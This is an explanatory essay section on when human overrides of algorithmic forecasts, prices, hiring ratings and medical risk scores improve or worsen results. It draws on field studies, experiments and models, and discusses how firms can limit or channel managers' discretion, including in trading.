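Merchants have to lower forecasts that are too high and raise ones that are too low often enough to make up for the noise they add. Kesavan and colleagues calculate that the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance as noise but removed 4,130 by offsetting the model's errors.

Across 24 merchants and 17,476 products, the fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about 97% of the net gain in profit from the adjustments. Those products also brought in about 83% of the gross margin, so most of the gain could be expected to come from them. The adjustments reduced profit on some low-margin products. The merchants had changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, regardless of margin, and could probably have skipped most of that work without losing money.

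Growth-stage products again benefited most. The merchants' changes cut the average squared forecast error for those products by about 60%, but barely changed it for established ones.

### Large and small adjustments

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in which people had adjusted a computer's forecast. The adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. The analysis also confirmed a 2009 finding by Fildes and other colleagues that upward changes are more likely to make a forecast worse. Downward changes typically helped, especially large ones.

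One possible reason is that people raise forecasts out of optimism, but cut them sharply only when they know something specific, such as that a big customer has left. However, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and the forecasters often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. A procedure that corrected the bias in people's adjustments improved the forecasts. For example, if a planner's increases are usually twice as large as they should be, software can halve them.

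Store managers change the timing of automatic orders as well as the quantity. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, Chen, Hu and Li (2022) report that van Donselaar and co-authors found in 2010 that managers often changed automatic orders. Some of these changes may be sensible. If most deliveries arrive on Friday, a manager might order early so that her staff can unpack the goods on a quieter day, saving labour the system may not account for.

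### Fashion prices at Zalando

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm choose a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers can override it only to cut a price further, and must propose the same discount in every country. Their changes accounted for about 7% of daily prices. Pricing managers in each country then approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only the overall level of discounts.

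In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, tested category managers' changes to the algorithm's prices by blocking some of them. One experiment, covering 32,000 products in 12 countries, considered only changes for which the company's software predicted a lower profit margin than at the algorithm's price. Blocking these changes raised profits.

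Another experiment covered 650,000 products from the whole range in eight countries. Blocking every override reduced revenue but had no significant effect on profit. This could happen if deeper discounts sell more clothes but earn less on each one. Overrides that the software rated highly did increase profits.

The average effect on profit was close to zero because good and bad overrides roughly offset each other. The software could partly predict which overrides would be good. These predictions are useful, but if they rely on the same demand forecasts as the algorithm, the software could reject a manager's change just when she has spotted a fashion trend that the forecasts missed.

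### Hiring against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for similar low-skilled service jobs. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone. The median worker stayed only 99 days, so the firms particularly wanted people who would stay longer. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

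Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. Across 91,000 hires by 445 managers, the managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after allowing for the ratings of everyone who applied. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, their hires should have stayed longer.

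This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide. The data don't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned a manager down, hiring anyone else would look like an exception. An unpleasant workplace might put off the best applicants and lose workers quickly, even if its manager never overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit such problems. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter service to get more productive workers, and found no sign of it in the firms that recorded output.

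### Less information but more consistency

People can do worse than a model even when it has less information than they do. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (2024), Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer describe an experiment at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They modelled each salesperson's past pricing, then showed each one the price from their own model as they prepared a quote. Profit on these quotes was 11% higher than on those in a comparison group.

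The model was based only on pricing practices the salesperson already used, but it applied them more consistently. A salesperson who has just lost two orders might quote too low on the third, but her mood doesn't affect the model's quotes. In the researchers' simulations, salespeople still did better than their models on unusual or complex quotes.

### Why people override badly

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named one cause "algorithm aversion", the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person, especially after seeing it make a mistake. In the forecasting example, if errors follow a bell curve, the model will be wrong by more than 20 units about once in 22 forecasts, and the manager about once in three. If the model places 100 orders a week, she will see four or five errors that large every week. They may lead her to stop trusting the model, although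 she would have made about 32 herself.

Reputation can also lead people to override too often. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows mathematically how this could happen even if everyone is rational. Suppose skilled analysts are right 80% of the time, the firm's algorithm 70% and less skilled analysts 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree with the algorithm, skilled analysts are right 63% of the time and less skilled analysts only 39%, so the firm would like only the skilled ones to override. But if only they did, every override would be a sign of skill, so less skilled analysts would start overriding too.

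Weitzner cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, though he accepts that some of the judges may have been mistaken. Checking who was right doesn't fully solve the problem, because it persists in his model even though the employer sees the outcome. A long record of overrides would probably help more than a single result.

Sometimes people override an algorithm because they have a different goal. A store manager whose boss complains about empty shelves but not about waste has a good reason to raise every order. A recruiter may prefer applicants she would enjoy working with. Both may already forecast well, so training in forecasting would not change what they do.

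### Accepting bad advice

People can also trust an algorithm when they shouldn't. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, point out that people sometimes make worse decisions with an algorithm's advice than they would alone. They cite a review of 53 studies that measured the performance of people alone, algorithms alone, and people helped by an algorithm. The last group did best in only 16 of the studies.

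McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined the results of many experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. A well-weighted average of two independent forecasts still beats both of them, but people given a recommendation don't calculate the best weight, and often rely on the recommendation too much or too little.

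In the example, ignoring the manager entirely raises the error only from 8.9 to 10. Ignoring her raises it much more when she knows something important. Suppose a town fair or other unusual event occurs on 5% of days, and the model's error is then 40 while hers is still 20. If she accepts the model's forecast on those days, the typical error is twice what it would be if she used her own.

The meta-analysis appeared in 2024, so it does not cover models released since. More accurate models leave less room for people to help. If the model's error falls from 10 to 5 and the manager's stays at 20, the best weight on her forecast falls from 20% to about 6%, and using it reduces the error only from 5 to 4.9. Equal weights would double the error. But a model that makes better use of past sales still can't account for the fair unless someone gives it that information. A language-model agent that reads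 local news could get the information without her, and she would lose part of her advantage.

### When overrides help customers instead

In most of these studies, a good override increases the firm's profit, but pricing is different if the algorithm earns more by keeping prices high. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people each play a firm competing against one rival. The firm with the lower price won all 60 customers, firms with equal prices shared them, and no customer would pay more than 4.

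One group of participants set their own prices. A second group could choose, at the start of each of five games, to let an algorithm set prices for the whole game. A third group could take the same algorithm's advice and override it in any round. The algorithm charged 4 as long as its rival did. If the rival undercut that price, the algorithm charged 1 in the next round.

As in the petrol station example, the punishment made undercutting unprofitable. A firm that cut its price from 4 to 3 gained 60 in that round, but lost 90 in the next if both firms then charged 1.

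About 82% of participants used the algorithm when they could override it, compared with 53% when they had to give it full control. This fits earlier work by Dietvorst and co-authors, who found that people are less averse to algorithms they can partly control. But participants often undercut the recommended price and had trouble returning to the high price.

| Group | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
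|---|---|---|
| People set prices | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Algorithm sets prices if chosen | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Algorithm advises, people can override | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The right to override probably reduced the firms' profits, but it saved customers money, so an owner and a regulator could disagree about whether the overrides improved results. The same conflict arose over RealPage's rent software.

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) suggests that newer language models may be better than people at keeping prices high. In a different pricing game, language models wrote the rules that set each seller's prices. The average price across 75 pairs of models was 3.55, about the same as when people wrote the rules without special help. In the 15 pairs where both models used step-by-step reasoning, the average was 5.20. This is a small sample, but it suggests that removing people from pricing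 could cost customers more as models improve.

### Ways to limit discretion

A firm can limit how far a manager may move the model's forecast, instead of allowing any change or none. The table shows the original example with such limits, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that the manager always moves the forecast as close to her own as the rule allows.

| Rule | Typical error, in units |
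|---|---|
| Use the model's forecast unchanged | 10 |
| Manager may enter any number | 20 |
| Manager may move the forecast by up to 10 | 10.4 |
| Manager may move the forecast by up to 5 | 9.3 |
| Weighted average, with 20% on the manager | 8.9 |

A tight limit gets most of the benefit of the best average and is easy to explain to staff, but it does badly in the rare cases that call for a large change. If the maker recalls a product, the right forecast is zero, and a manager who can lower it only from 100 to 95 will be left with stock she can't sell. Fildes and colleagues also found evidence that large downward changes help, which is another argument against using one limit for every case.

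People can also set limits on the algorithm. Chen, Hu and Li give the example of a petrol station whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon while the station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager caps the price at $5.00. They prove that such a cap usually does not help if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the person's rule does not. It can help if the algorithm does not properly account for competitors, uses the wrong model of demand or learns from faulty data. A fund's cap on the size of each holding gives similar protection against a mistaken forecast.

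Requiring a written reason for each override discourages casual changes, and Amazon has asked its managers to justify theirs. A firm can also use the reasons to learn which overrides work. It might find that those marked "supplier's advertising campaign" usually make money and those marked "looks too high" do not. To avoid discouraging good overrides, the firm could also ask managers to explain a random sample of the recommendations they accept.

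Another approach is to send people only the unusual cases. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer propose a program that assigns each quote to either the model or the salesperson. In the example with the fair, using the model every day gives a typical error of 13.2 over the whole year. If the manager takes over only on the unusual days, the error falls to 10.7. If she takes over on all the unusual days, she can also take over by mistake on up to about a fifth of ordinary days before the store would do better using the model every day.

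An algorithm also need not treat cases the same way a person does. In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 hiring decisions using different recommendation algorithms. They designed the most successful one on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People using it did better than people working alone or any of the algorithms alone.

Firms can also give discretion to some employees and not others. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, compared an algorithm with individual Chinese doctors who assessed the risk of problems in pregnancy. The algorithm was convincingly better than 46.1% of the doctors. In a test on separate records, replacing only those doctors with the algorithm raised the detection rate for problem pregnancies by 46.6% and reduced the false alarm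 rate by 10.1%.

Feng and colleagues warn that differences between doctors can reflect priorities as well as ability. A doctor may raise many false alarms because they think missing a dangerous pregnancy is much worse. The firm or hospital therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can say whose judgement is better.

Managers can also feed their knowledge into the algorithm instead of overriding it. In research described by Chen, Hu and Li, Ibrahim and co-authors studied predictions of how long surgeries will take. They suggest asking people how much their private information should change the forecast, then giving the algorithm that adjustment as an input. The algorithm can learn from past cases how much weight to give the adjustment, which people find hard to judge themselves.

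Overrides affect what the algorithm learns, even when nobody plans it. If software has only charged €50 for a coat, it has no direct evidence of how many would sell at €40 until a manager tries that price. Charles River Associates' *human in the loop dynamic pricing*, a consultancy's summary of research, reports that early interventions can be valuable because they improve this learning. This could be another reason people are more useful with new products, though a planned price experiment would provide the same information more reliably.

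### How much applies to trading?

None of these field studies took place at a hedge fund, but some of the lessons probably apply there, above all that people are most useful when the model has little relevant history. Examples might be a newly listed company, which is a bit like a growth-stage car part, or a lawsuit that is not yet in the data, which is like the town fair.

Reputation is likely to matter at funds too. Weitzner says his model could apply to investment decisions if the firm can later tell whether an investment it rejected would have succeeded, which a fund can do by checking the share price. A portfolio manager who never disagrees with the fund's algorithm may struggle to justify her pay.

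But traders usually have less useful private information than store managers. The store manager benefits from knowing about the fair even if her competitors know too. If many investors know about a company's new product, the share price probably reflects it already, and insider-trading laws may forbid a trader to use information that only she has. Overriding a forecast is therefore less likely to help at a fund than in a store. This objection doesn't apply to a fund manager who cuts leverage in a crisis to keep the fund from failing.

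Funds also get noisier feedback. Suppose a manager cancels purchases that would have lost an average of 0.5% over the following week, and each share has a weekly volatility of 4%, like the toolmaker in the first section. If the trades are independent, the expected t-statistic of her record reaches 2 only after

$$\left(\frac{2\times4\%}{0.5\%}\right)^2=256$$

cancelled trades. A manager who cancels one on every trading day could collect that many in about a year, but one who intervenes twice a year would need 128 years.
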